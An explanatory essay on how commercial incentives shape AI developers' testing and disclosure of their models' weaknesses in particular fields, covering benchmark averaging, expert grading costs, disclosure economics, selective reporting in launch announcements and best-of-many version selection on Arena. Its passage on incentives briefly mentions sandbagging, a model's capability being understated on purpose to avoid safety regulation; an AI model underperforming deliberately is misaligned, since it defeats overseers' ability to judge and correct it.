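# How commercial incentives shape what AI developers do with evidence that their models are weak in a field

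## Domain weakness and how a developer learns of it

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train AI models that can write, calculate, read images and answer questions on almost any subject. They sell access to the same general-purpose model to hospitals, law firms, banks and members of the public, but no model does all of this work equally well. The company that trains and releases a model is its developer. A business or professional that builds a service on someone else's model, or uses it to serve clients, is a deployer. The developer usually knows the most about its model's weaknesses because it holds the test results and usage records, but its revenue also depends on the model's reputation. Deployers and their clients mostly have to rely on what the developer chooses to tell them.

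A domain weakness is a field, or a type of task, in which a model performs markedly worse than its general reputation or its marketing suggests. A model can do a field's work about as well as a junior professional and still have a domain weakness there, if its developer has marketed it as the equal of a senior one. Claims about some fields can also raise expectations in others. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it called the model's performance "state-of-the-art" in software engineering, mathematics and scientific research, among other fields. The announcement included praise for the model's legal work from Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A buyer who read that would reasonably expect the model to be competent in accounting or pharmacy too.

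### How an average covers a weak field

Much of a model's reputation rests on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks and scoring rules that researchers use to compare models. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark usually pairs each input with the desired output, known as the ground truth, and uses a metric to reduce the model's successes and failures to a single number.

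That last step can hide a weak field. Suppose tax questions make up 2% of a test, and a model gets 40% of them right but 92% of everything else. Its overall score is 0.98 × 92 + 0.02 × 40, or about 91%. A rival that did as well on tax as on everything else would score 92%. The one-point gap would not reveal the first model's weakness in tax, and choosing that model would be a bad mistake for an accountant.

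Real breakdowns of scores show similar unevenness, though seldom so neatly. In medicine, *LiveMedBench* (2026) reports that models did better in gastroenterology and emergency medicine than in dentistry, paediatric surgery or allergy, probably because common conditions fill more of the training data. In corporate finance, *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) compares the ranking of models by average accuracy with their ranking on each skill. The correlation, which would be 1 if the rankings were always identical, averaged 0.84 for commercial models and 0.70 for open-source models, so average accuracy is a decent but imperfect guide to performance on individual skills.

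A general ranking can be a much poorer guide to a field that its tests leave out. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) scored 33 models on questions from Thai court decisions and compared the rankings of 13 of them with a general index of coding, agentic and knowledge tests. The two rankings roughly agreed across all 13 models, with a rank correlation of 0.67, but the correlation fell to 0.19 among the eight models highest on the index. Claude Fable 5.1 was sixth on the index and first in Thai law, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 was third on the index and eighth in Thai law. Eight models are too few to establish a correlation, as the paper acknowledges, and the Claude models used extended thinking on the index but not on the Thai test. Still, a Bangkok law firm choosing among the leading models would learn little from the general ranking.

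A low score in one field also needs careful interpretation. Narcotics was among the lowest-scoring of the 17 areas of Thai law in the same test because, in 69 of its 74 cases, the court had applied law that parliament later repealed, so a model that knew the current code well could still go wrong. Two tests of the same occupation may also give opposite results. *ORQA* (2026), a set of short professional questions, reports average accuracy of 42.2% on lawyers' questions and 82.8% on nurse practitioners'. On GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark in which experts compare a model's finished work with a professional's, lawyers were in the group of occupations where models did best and nurse practitioners in the group where they did worst. ORQA has only three to nine questions for each of these occupations, so its figures are shaky. But it requires the exact provision that governs a case, while GDPval requires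 a long document, and a model might well draft a persuasive memo based on the wrong rule. A developer therefore often needs a more specific description than "weak in law" to act on.

### Humanity's First Exam

An average can also mislead within a single subject, because it measures how often a model is right and not whether it is right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google researchers built around that difference, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and 100% when one success in several tries was enough. When they had to get every variant in a family right, repeatedly, they averaged 85.8%, and the best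 scored 92.4%.

Part of that drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors occur at random, it gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). In a chain of 23 steps, at least one failure is more likely than not. A deployer who automates a long procedure therefore depends on the consistent score, whichever score the developer advertised.

The sizes of these gaps do not transfer to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models had missed it at least once in four attempts. That rule favours questions that models answer inconsistently. But the finding that 97% and 86% can both accurately describe the same models on the same questions does transfer.

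The errors were also concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped far less there than on text. Some concentration was to be expected, because 316 of the 544 prompts include an image (technical report, cited in Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Misjudged position or direction made up 31% of the wrong answers, and miscounted objects made up 23%.

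A similar fault may exist in radiology, though that is a very different task from counting mugs. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) had experts grade seven leading systems on 32 real patients' cases, most of them built around medical images, and concluded that the models stop reading an image at the first finding. They chose cases with features known to trip up pattern-matching, and one author works for a company that invites AI developers to test their models on the unpublished cases. The result is a reason to study more closely how models read medical images, but it doesn't show how often a model misses something in an ordinary clinic.

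Professional benchmarks sometimes adopt the same all-or-nothing standard. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) sets 70 spreadsheet tasks from 13 professional fields and passes an attempt only if it meets every criterion. The top model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3%. Tasks have about 11 criteria each, so a model that met about 92% of individual criteria would get a similar result if its misses were independent. A developer could truthfully advertise either the pass rate or the share of criteria met.

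### What it costs to know that an answer is right

All of these scores depend on somebody knowing the right answer. In mathematics, even a difficult question is often easy to mark, because it has one agreed result and a program can compare the model's output with it. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, which describes a test of very hard academic questions, gives this as the reason that scoring is easy. Software is similar, since a program either passes its tests or fails them.

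A treatment plan, a legal memo or a recommendation to refinance a company has no single correct text, so someone qualified has to read it. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) hired professionals to compare unlabelled pieces of work, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Their design called for nine comparisons per task for each model, across 220 tasks. Scoring one model would therefore take 1,980 comparisons, or roughly 2,000 hours of expert time, and somewhat less where a grader ranked several models' work in one sitting. Two experts judging the same work agreed 71% of the time, and an AI model used as an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

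Researchers usually correct such percentages for luck with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. One way to raise kappa is to break a judgement into small pieces with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that experts write for each task. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, asked two investment bankers to mark 2,464 narrow yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a figure in a slide matched the source data. The bankers agreed on 92.1% of them, compared with about 56% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.82.

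Rubrics help less when the criteria call for judgement. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) found a kappa of only 0.589 between experts grading answers to legal and financial questions, even though independent experts had accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. Experts could agree on what a good answer contains but disagree about whether a particular answer contained it. The best automated graders agreed with the experts about as closely as the experts agreed with each other, which makes testing cheaper but doesn't resolve the experts' disagreement. Physicians also disagree over rubrics.

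Some disagreements between experts matter little. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two experts answered questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. They agreed outright on 65.2% of 500 items, and the paper classes only 8.4% of the disputed cases as clinically significant disagreements. Most of the rest were equivalent answers or trivial differences. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), however, argues that when experts' answers vary widely enough, scoring against the majority view cannot distinguish a real expert from someone labelling at random. A developer with a poor result in a professional field therefore has to ask whether the model or the marking is at fault, and the answer may be unclear.

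### Where the evidence comes from

Developers run their own tests before and after release, and these can reveal very specific faults. GDPval found that more than half of the PDFs GPT-5 generated contained stray black squares. Expert reviewers can give reasons as well as scores. In the same project, they wrote down why they preferred one piece of work to another, and OpenAI's researchers sorted the explanations into types of failure.

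Once a model is on sale, its developer can see how people use it. Akyürek and colleagues cite analyses by Anthropic and OpenAI that place legal and business work among the most common professional uses of their chatbots. These companies therefore know that people ask their models legal questions, but they can less easily tell from the logs whether the answers were right, because a user who receives confident bad advice may thank the model and leave.

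Developers learn of some weaknesses through public complaints. Kelly and colleagues began Humanity's First Exam by collecting widely shared social-media posts about models' elementary mistakes, and Google then offered $50,000 in prizes to people who could find more. Such posts spread when any reader can spot the mistake, so a post about a wrong dosage or a missed filing deadline is unlikely to go viral.

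Outside studies detect the less visible errors. Tobey, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare*, recount a Microsoft Research study of six leading models that scored well on medical benchmarks. The models often guessed correctly even after the researchers removed the images that the questions were about, which suggests that the good scores partly measured skill at taking tests. However, *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds notably fewer models with reported scores on specialist regulatory and financial tests than on coding and general reasoning. For many models and many fields, there is no public result.

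### From evidence to action

A developer decides, roughly in this order, whether to test its model in a field, publish the result, fix any weakness, restrict the model's use there, warn users, and release the model anyway.

Developers can easily postpone testing. In medicine, the researcher Deborah Raji told Science News that evaluation is "very much an afterthought" (*Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*). Published results usually appear in a model card, a document that developers release with a model to describe its tests, intended uses and limits. Longer versions are called system cards. A developer can publish a table of results by field, only the average, or something in between. OpenAI published GDPval results by occupation but, according to *ORQA*, only in a small graphic on a website and never as a table.

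Some weaknesses can be fixed quickly. A general instruction to check its own files removed GPT-5's black squares, though it cut the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors only from 86% to 64%. Missing knowledge is harder to fix. *CRAFT* (2026) describes a method that groups failed rubric criteria into weak skills and generates training data aimed at them. Its average scores were higher than those of two comparison methods in finance for all four models, and in law for three of the four. Specialist training can also make a model worse. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that OpenThai 2.0 Legal, a model with extra training on Thai legal text, recalled no more law than the model it came from. It had also stopped using the search tool, and with the tool available it scored 0.58 points out of ten lower than the original model.

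If the fault remains, the developer can restrict how people use the model. Its usage policy might, for instance, forbid tailored medical advice without a qualified professional. Such a rule moves responsibility to the deployer without changing the model. A less demanding option is to warn users that answers in a field may be wrong but let them continue. A warning works best when it names the field and the kind of error. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues, in economic terms, that a model's usefulness depends on whether people can find out where it is reliable, as well as on its average quality.

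A developer may release a general model on schedule even though it hasn't tested the model in some fields and knows it is weak in others. This can be defensible, since a model that is bad at tax law may still be very good at chemistry, but it becomes harder to defend as the developer markets the model more broadly.

### Not knowing, not saying, and judging kindly

If a model card has no figure for tax law, outsiders cannot tell why. The developer may never have run the test. Staff may also have run it and seen a bad score, which the company then left out. That would be concealment, and if the card does report the good results, it is also selective reporting, even though every published figure may be accurate. Or staff may have seen the bad score and persuaded themselves that it did not count, on the grounds that the rubric was too harsh, the graders disagreed, real customers ask easier questions,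 or the next version will be better. That is motivated judgement, which does not involve lying.

Motivated judgement is the hardest to identify because the reasons given for dismissing a bad result are sometimes correct. The Thai narcotics score did reflect repealed law, and a handful of questions is too few to judge an occupation. The sign to look for is uneven scrutiny. A team that reruns a disappointing test with a new prompt and a new grader, but accepts a flattering score the first time, is judging its own evidence too favourably, even if each step seemed reasonable to the people who took it. Dated test records could separate ignorance from concealment, but detecting motivated judgement would also require a record of how the same team treated its good results. Outsiders rarely have either kind of record.

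These problems need different remedies. Requiring developers to publish test results does nothing about tests that nobody ran, and requiring them to test does little good if they can decide afterwards which results were sound.

These categories are not always distinct. A developer may choose not to find out about a weakness, because testing costs money and a bad result may reduce sales. Tobey and colleagues report that US state attorneys general have already pressed AI companies on this point in one area, with letters warning of legal consequences if they fail to use their data on user interactions to reduce the mental-health risks of chatbots. Knowledge can also differ within a company. An evaluation team may have poor scores in tax law that the people writing the launch announcement have never seen, in which case there is no single answer to what "the developer" knew.

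## Why a developer may test less or say less

A company that sells one model to many professions can lose sales by admitting that the model is bad at one of them. Accountants who read about a poor tax score may buy elsewhere, and lawyers may wonder what else the model gets wrong. If two companies launch models in the same month and only one publishes its model's tax failures, a hurried reader will conclude that the other model has none.

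Eriksson and colleagues cite research that treats benchmarks as part of corporate marketing, which companies use to attract customers and investors and to show that they have beaten their competitors. Companies create many of the benchmarks and focus them on tasks that could be very profitable. A field that earns little is therefore less likely to have a good test, however much it matters to the people who work in it.

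Expert testing also costs money, which can explain why many fields go untested, but hardly why a developer would skip a field that it advertises. At an assumed $100 an hour, the roughly 2,000 hours of marking that GDPval's design requires would cost about $200,000 per model. For comparison, Eriksson and colleagues mention an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. A test of 30 tasks in one field, with nine expert comparisons for each, would cost around $27,000 to mark, plus the cost of writing the tasks. A large developer can afford that for tax law, but may well not do it for fifty fields at every release.

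Other pressures encourage developers to be candid. Before signing a contract, a law firm can test a model on last year's files, where it already knows the answers, so a developer gains little by hiding a weakness that the firm will find within weeks. A sole practitioner or a member of the public can seldom run such a test. A developer that oversells its model in one field may lose customers' trust in others, and customers who suffer losses may sue. State attorneys general may also act, as their letters about chatbots and mental health suggest. Developers may occasionally understate a model's capability on purpose, a practice researchers call sandbagging, for instance to avoid safety regulation. But that motive applies to dangerous capabilities, and a poor score in bookkeeping would not help a developer avoid such regulation.

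### Why silence ought to fail

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) argues that a seller with bad news should reveal it even if no law requires this. He imagines a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may reveal as little as it likes but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the box has no label, they conclude that it is empty. The seller therefore does best to print the true number. Grossman chose a monopolist with no repeat customers because such a seller has the most to gain by misleading people.

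The same reasoning applies to AI models. Suppose that the quality of developers' models in tax law is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that every developer has measured its own model, and that buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If all developers stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 would publish. The developers still silent would then average 0.25, so those between 0.25 and 0.5 would publish too, and the average would halve again. This would continue until only a developer at zero had nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling.

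Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a more general version, in which a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. Since he can always reveal everything, he will never accept a worse sale than full disclosure would bring, so his report never leaves the buyer's estimate below the truth. But a rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so if they are never too low, they can never be too high either, which means the salesman conceals nothing that matters.

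Both arguments make the strong assumption that buyers can tell when a seller is withholding evidence. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom's buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which Milgrom calls an extreme form of verification. He suggests letting the amount of data vary in a way buyers could not check, but does not explore the idea.

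### Hiding among the untested

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. In Dye's model, a manager may have no information. Investors then cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent without revealing it.

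In the tax example, let a share p of developers hold a test result. The rest have none and cannot prove it. Suppose that developers whose result is below some threshold t stay silent. The silent group then contains the untested developers, a share 1 − p with an average quality of 1/2, and the badly performing tested ones, a share p·t with an average quality of t/2. Buyers who understand this will estimate a silent developer's quality as

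[(1 − p)/2 + p·t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p·t]

A developer exactly at the threshold must do equally well by publishing, which earns it t, and by staying silent. Setting the estimate equal to t and rearranging gives

p·t² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

If p is 0.75, t is 1/3. A quarter of all developers are silent because they never tested, and another quarter because they tested and got a result below 1/3. Buyers value every silent model at 1/3, which is correct on average but too low for the untested models, which average 1/2, and too high for the models with hidden results, which average 1/6.

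The equation's general solution is t = s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − p. The share of developers who stay silent is also s, and the share of silent developers with a bad result is 1 − s.

| Developers with a result (p) | Threshold for publishing (t) | Developers who stay silent | Silent developers with a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.46 | 87% | 13% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
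| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 96% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As p approaches 100%, t falls to 0 and unravelling returns, but slowly. Even when 99% of developers have tested, those with the worst 9% of results still do better by hiding them. An industry where nearly every developer tests could therefore still have a good deal of concealment, as long as buyers cannot see who has tested.

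In Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, some investors can find out whether a company has received information. The more likely they are to know, the lower the threshold for disclosure, so even an imperfect way of checking whether a test exists should lead developers to disclose more bad results. Bidders in Dye's model compete for the company in an auction, and the expected price falls at first as more of them become informed, then rises once most are. This pattern comes from bidders' fear of overpaying, so it may not apply to AI subscriptions. If it did, a developer could lose money by becoming slightly more transparent, even if much greater transparency would be profitable.

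### When it pays not to know

In Dye's setting, chance determines who has information, but an AI developer chooses whether to run a test. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives firms that choice. Each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product is likely to do, at a cost that varies from firm to firm. The paper compares a rule that lets firms keep the results secret with one that forces them to publish.

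Being able to keep a bad result secret encourages a developer to test. In the tax example with p at 0.75, a developer that does not test earns 1/3. A developer that tests still earns 1/3 if the result is bad, because it can stay silent, and earns more if the result is good. It earns 5/9 on average, so testing adds 2/9, or about 0.22, before subtracting the cost of the test.

If a law makes developers publish every result they have, buyers no longer suspect untested developers of hiding something, so they value those models at 1/2. A developer that tests and publishes also earns 1/2 on average, so it won't test if testing costs anything. In Polinsky and Shavell's own model, a firm can adjust its price once it knows the result, so a test keeps some value under a duty to publish, but always less than if the firm could keep the result secret. If sales fall in a straight line as the price rises,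 a firm under the duty gains exactly half of what society gains from the test.

Which rule is better for the public depends on the case. If firms must publish their results, buyers see whatever bad news exists. If firms can keep results secret, they test more and so publish more good news. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that decides between the two rules. They note that a government able to regulate testing perfectly should also require disclosure, but regulators rarely know enough to regulate testing that well. For example, US rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and did not require durability tests of the brake cables. Similarly, a regulator who required AI developers to test their models on "legal work" could easily leave out tax.

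Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information, and that a duty to disclose is socially desirable when it falls on sellers. Some information only tells people early what they would have learned anyway, so money spent on getting it may be wasted. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* argues that the case for a duty weakens when owners know more than buyers even before they investigate, and that voluntary disclosure then does better under certain conditions. AI developers usually know more than buyers before they commission a new test. A duty to publish may still be a good idea for AI, but it could leave buyers with fewer results unless something also obliges or encourages developers to test.

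A test can harm a developer beyond what it costs to run, because the developer can't be certain of keeping a bad result secret. An employee may leak it, or a court may order the company to produce it. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a state, unlike a private auditor, can compel testimony and issue subpoenas. If a lawsuit then depends on what the developer knew, a record of the weakness is worse for the company than no record. Deliberately avoiding knowledge for such reasons is called strategic ignorance. Managers can do this without forbidding any test. They can leave the tax evaluation out of the budget each quarter, or ask for a test of "professional skills" so broad that its result won't identify a weakness in any particular field.

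The form of liability affects how tempting it is for a firm to test less or say less. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product does, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell show that this gives the firm its own reason to learn about risks. If users can prevent some of the harm, the firm also gains by disclosing the risks it finds. For example, an accountant who knows that a model misapplies depreciation rules can check those answers before filing. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took too little care in making the product. In their model, a firm that took enough care therefore has the same reasons to keep quiet as it would with no liability at all.

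### Buyers who are not suspicious enough

In Dye's model, sellers who stay silent about their results need buyers to think they might be untested. Sellers can also benefit from silence when buyers fail to draw the right conclusion from it. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) studied this in an experimental game in which senders held private information and receivers had to act without it unless the sender disclosed it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were too trusting about what had been withheld, at least when they did not get repeated feedback. Senders' stated beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average, and how much they withheld was strongly related to those beliefs.

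A small change to the tax example shows how much trusting buyers could matter. Let every developer have a test result, and let everyone know this, so that unravelling should be complete. Now suppose that a share w of buyers read nothing into silence and value a silent model at 0.5, and that the price reflects the average of all buyers' estimates. The threshold becomes

t = w/(1 + w)

If half of the buyers are this trusting, the third of developers with the worst results stay silent, the same share as when a quarter of developers had no result and every buyer was rational. If one buyer in five is trusting, the worst sixth still stay silent. These shares of trusting buyers are invented, and a hospital's purchasing department may well be warier than the players in an abstract game.

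The finding about feedback may matter most for AI. A law firm that tests a model on its own files quickly learns what the developer left out. But an accountant may discover a mistake only when the tax authority audits the return, perhaps years later, and by then the developer may have replaced the model several times. Buyers like the accountant have few chances to learn that a developer's silence was a bad sign.

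### How honest staff reach flattering results

In the economic models, a seller who has a test result knows what it means. But motivated judgement can lead a team to misread its own results, even when it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

Suppose a model's true score in tax law is 70, and scores from single runs of the test vary around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The team expects at least 70. When a run scores lower, someone suspects a bad prompt, fixes it and reruns the test. The team then accepts the second score, whatever it is. If the fixes make no difference, the accepted scores will average about 72, because half of them are first scores that average about 74 and the other half are second scores that average 70.

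Published work often omits the information that would reveal limited testing or disclosure. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis which found that at most ten of 24 leading language-model benchmarks repeated their evaluations or reported statistical significance. Other research in their review found that documentation for benchmark datasets often explains in detail how to use the data but leaves out its shortcomings.

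A developer can also publish a misleadingly high score in good faith, because nobody has a reason to question it. In one case from the review, a model appeared to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy. Researchers found that it had learned to recognise chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. When they removed the images with drains from the training data, performance fell by more than 20%.

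Much of this evidence concerns researchers in general, including academics with nothing to sell. Eriksson and colleagues call the weak incentive to disclose limitations a general problem in science. The evidence shows that sincere people produce and publish overly favourable results, but it does not measure how much a company's commercial interest adds to the problem.

### How well the models fit AI developers

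The rule against lying fits published scores fairly well, but not the language around them. Grossman observes that a doctor can prove which medical school he attended, but not that he is "the best ulcer doctor in the world", because nobody has defined "best". A score on a public tax test is like the first claim, while a claim to be "state-of-the-art" in professional work is closer to the second. Even scores can be hard to check. Only four of the 24 benchmarks in the analysis that Eriksson and colleagues cite came with scripts for replicating the results. In many professional fields, experts also disagree about how to mark answers.

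Grossman suggests that a warranty can take the place of disclosure when buyers cannot verify quality. A car maker cannot easily prove that it builds cars well, but it can promise to pay if one breaks down, and buyers will think worse of a maker that refuses. An AI developer could promise to cover any tax penalty that its model's errors cause. But the argument holds only if the chance of a breakdown depends on the seller's quality alone, and a tax penalty might also result from a vague prompt or a missing receipt. Even a developer with an excellent model could therefore refuse to offer a warranty, so buyers would learn little from a refusal.

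Dye's assumption that buyers cannot tell who holds a result fits some fields much better than others. People use chatbots for legal work so often that it is hard to believe a large developer has no evidence about its model's legal answers. In the table's terms, p is probably high for law and low for forestry, so a buyer should take silence about law as a much worse sign than silence about forestry.

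The economic models fit AI developers least well in assuming that each seller has one product with one quality. A general-purpose AI model's quality varies by field, and no buyer can absorb hundreds of results. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only k of the seller's N pieces of data. The seller then reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst of those. For a developer, this means choosing which benchmark scores to put in a launch announcement. If the lowest score in the announcement is 85%, a careful buyer can infer that the model's unreported score in tax law is probably 85% or lower, but not whether the model is competent or dangerous in that field.

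Polinsky and Shavell also assume that every firm makes a different product, so that no firm's disclosure affects another's sales. But AI developers sell close substitutes, often trained on similar data by similar methods. The first developer to publish a poor tax score may lose accountants to a rival whose model is just as bad. If accountants took the score as a warning about all such models, the rival would lose sales too, and would have a reason to publish its own score if it was better.

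## Which benchmark scores appear in a model launch

Developers usually announce a new model with a selection of benchmark scores. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records every benchmark that 11 leading developers named when they announced 139 models in 2025. The developers included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and four Chinese companies. They named 231 benchmarks in total, but none for about a fifth of the releases.

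Developers rarely chose the same tests. Of the benchmarks reported, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's releases, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common benchmark, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the releases analysed, the tenth most common in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%. A buyer trying to compare two new models on a particular test will therefore often find a score for only one of them, or for neither.

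Some of this variety has ordinary causes. The study covers models that produce images, audio and video as well as text, and a chemistry benchmark is irrelevant to a video generator. Also, 28.1% of the benchmarks came out in 2025, so other developers had had little time to adopt them.

### The subjects that popular tests cover

None of the 15 most popular benchmarks is devoted to law, medicine or finance, while ten include mathematics. Baack and colleagues also sorted all 231 benchmarks by what their creators say they test. Their percentages imply 51 benchmarks for mathematics and 25 for coding, but only two for health. Both date from 2025, the year OpenAI released its own medical test, HealthBench. Law and finance have no category, so any tests of them must fall under a broader one, such as "reasoning and knowledge".

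Professional questions do appear in tests of general knowledge, and 74.5% of the announcements included at least one of the five most popular of these. Baack and colleagues counted the questions in the five tests by field:

| Field | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Science, including mathematics | 30.4% |
| Humanities and social sciences | 18.8% |
| Business | 12.1% |
| Technology and engineering | 11.6% |
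| Health and medicine | 11.5% |
| Law | 7.3% |
| Other or unspecified | 5.2% |
| Art and design | 3.1% |

These shares probably overstate how much a typical announcement covers law. They pool all the questions, so the largest tests count most, regardless of how often developers use them. GPQA Diamond ranked first among closed models, which customers can use only through a company's own service. Its questions are 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology. MMMU, which tests models on images as well as text, ranked second and has no separate category for law. MMLU-Pro, in which 9% of questions are about law, ranked 16th among closed models, and the older MMLU, which also has law questions, ranked 35th. A developer can therefore support a claim of expert-level knowledge without reporting results on any legal questions.

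The labels in announcements can also confuse readers. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under "reasoning", and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A lawyer who sees a high score for reasoning may not realise that it came from a coding test.

The study's main limit is that it covers only announcements, not model cards or research papers. It could have missed a poor legal score that a developer published the same day in a long technical document. Baack and colleagues also had no access to developers' internal results, so they could not tell whether a developer had run a test and left out the score or had never run it. They did show that the public would learn little from the announcements alone about how models perform in professional fields.

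### How accurate scores can hide a weak field

Suppose a developer tests its model in ten fields. The scores are 94, 92, 91, 90, 88, 85, 74, 70, 61 and, in tax law, 45. The average is 79. If the developer publishes only the best six, every published score is accurate, but readers see an average of 90 and no score below 85.

Outsiders can sometimes spot this kind of selection by comparing announcements. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), Chan pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4o announcement included only six of the ten standard benchmarks Anthropic had used to launch Claude 3. The subset also differed from the one in OpenAI's GPT-4 announcement. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o did worse than Claude 3 Opus on the missing tests, but had no scores to confirm this.

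The same announcement gave GPT-4o's MMLU score as 88.7% when prompted to reason step by step. The competing models were tested without that prompt, and GPT-4o scored 87.2% without it. OpenAI's caption disclosed the method for its own model but did not make clear that the others had been at a disadvantage.

Even when two companies report the same benchmark, their scores may not show how the models differ in particular fields. Google's PaLM scored 69.6% on MMLU, compared with 65% for an earlier OpenAI model, but Chan found the OpenAI model substantially better at coding and mathematics.

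Results are often missing from longer documents too, at least for multilingual tests. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) covers the technical reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 releases from 2024 to 2026. For eight of them (35%), the developer reported no result on any multilingual dataset. Developers listed the languages tested for 11 of the 15 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but for only one of the eight closed models.

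Developers differed in how candid they were. Kimi K2.5's developers described the model as "very English centric", which is a useful warning even without a score. Sarvam's developers trained their model on 22 Indian languages but seem to have reported results mainly on a new, AI-graded test rather than on widely used ones, so outsiders had little to compare the results with.

How often releases omit multilingual results depends on the sample. Uppadhyay and colleagues found no multilingual dataset in more than four (17%) of the 23 releases they studied. Baack and colleagues found MMMLU, a translated version of MMLU, in 24.5% of theirs. At either rate, a hospital in Nairobi or Hanoi would have no published multilingual results for most models on the market.

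### Choosing the best of 27 versions

A developer can also select among versions of a model. This has caused most dispute at Arena, a public leaderboard previously known as Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model. On its scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

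P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions of their models on Arena under false names and could then choose which to release. In a sample of contests from January to March 2025, they identified 27 private versions from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta's tests came just before it launched Llama 4. The abstract of the paper's conference version notes that one provider made a single model public, in second place, after 27 private tests. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they do not know how far Meta relied on them.

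Choosing the highest score produces an overestimate even if the versions are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error, which depends on who happened to vote and what they asked. The standard error measures the typical size of this error. Any one version has about a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors above its true level, but the chance that at least one of 27 does so is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or about 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 scores is two standard errors too high.

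Its size in points depends on the number of votes. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6.3 points. Singh and colleagues' own tests had wider margins, which imply a standard error of about 11 points if they are the usual 95% intervals.

| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | Excess if the standard error is 6.3 points | Excess if it is 11 points |
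|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 | 25 |

Singh and colleagues tested this on Arena by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had seemed strong in internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed that it had submitted models there.

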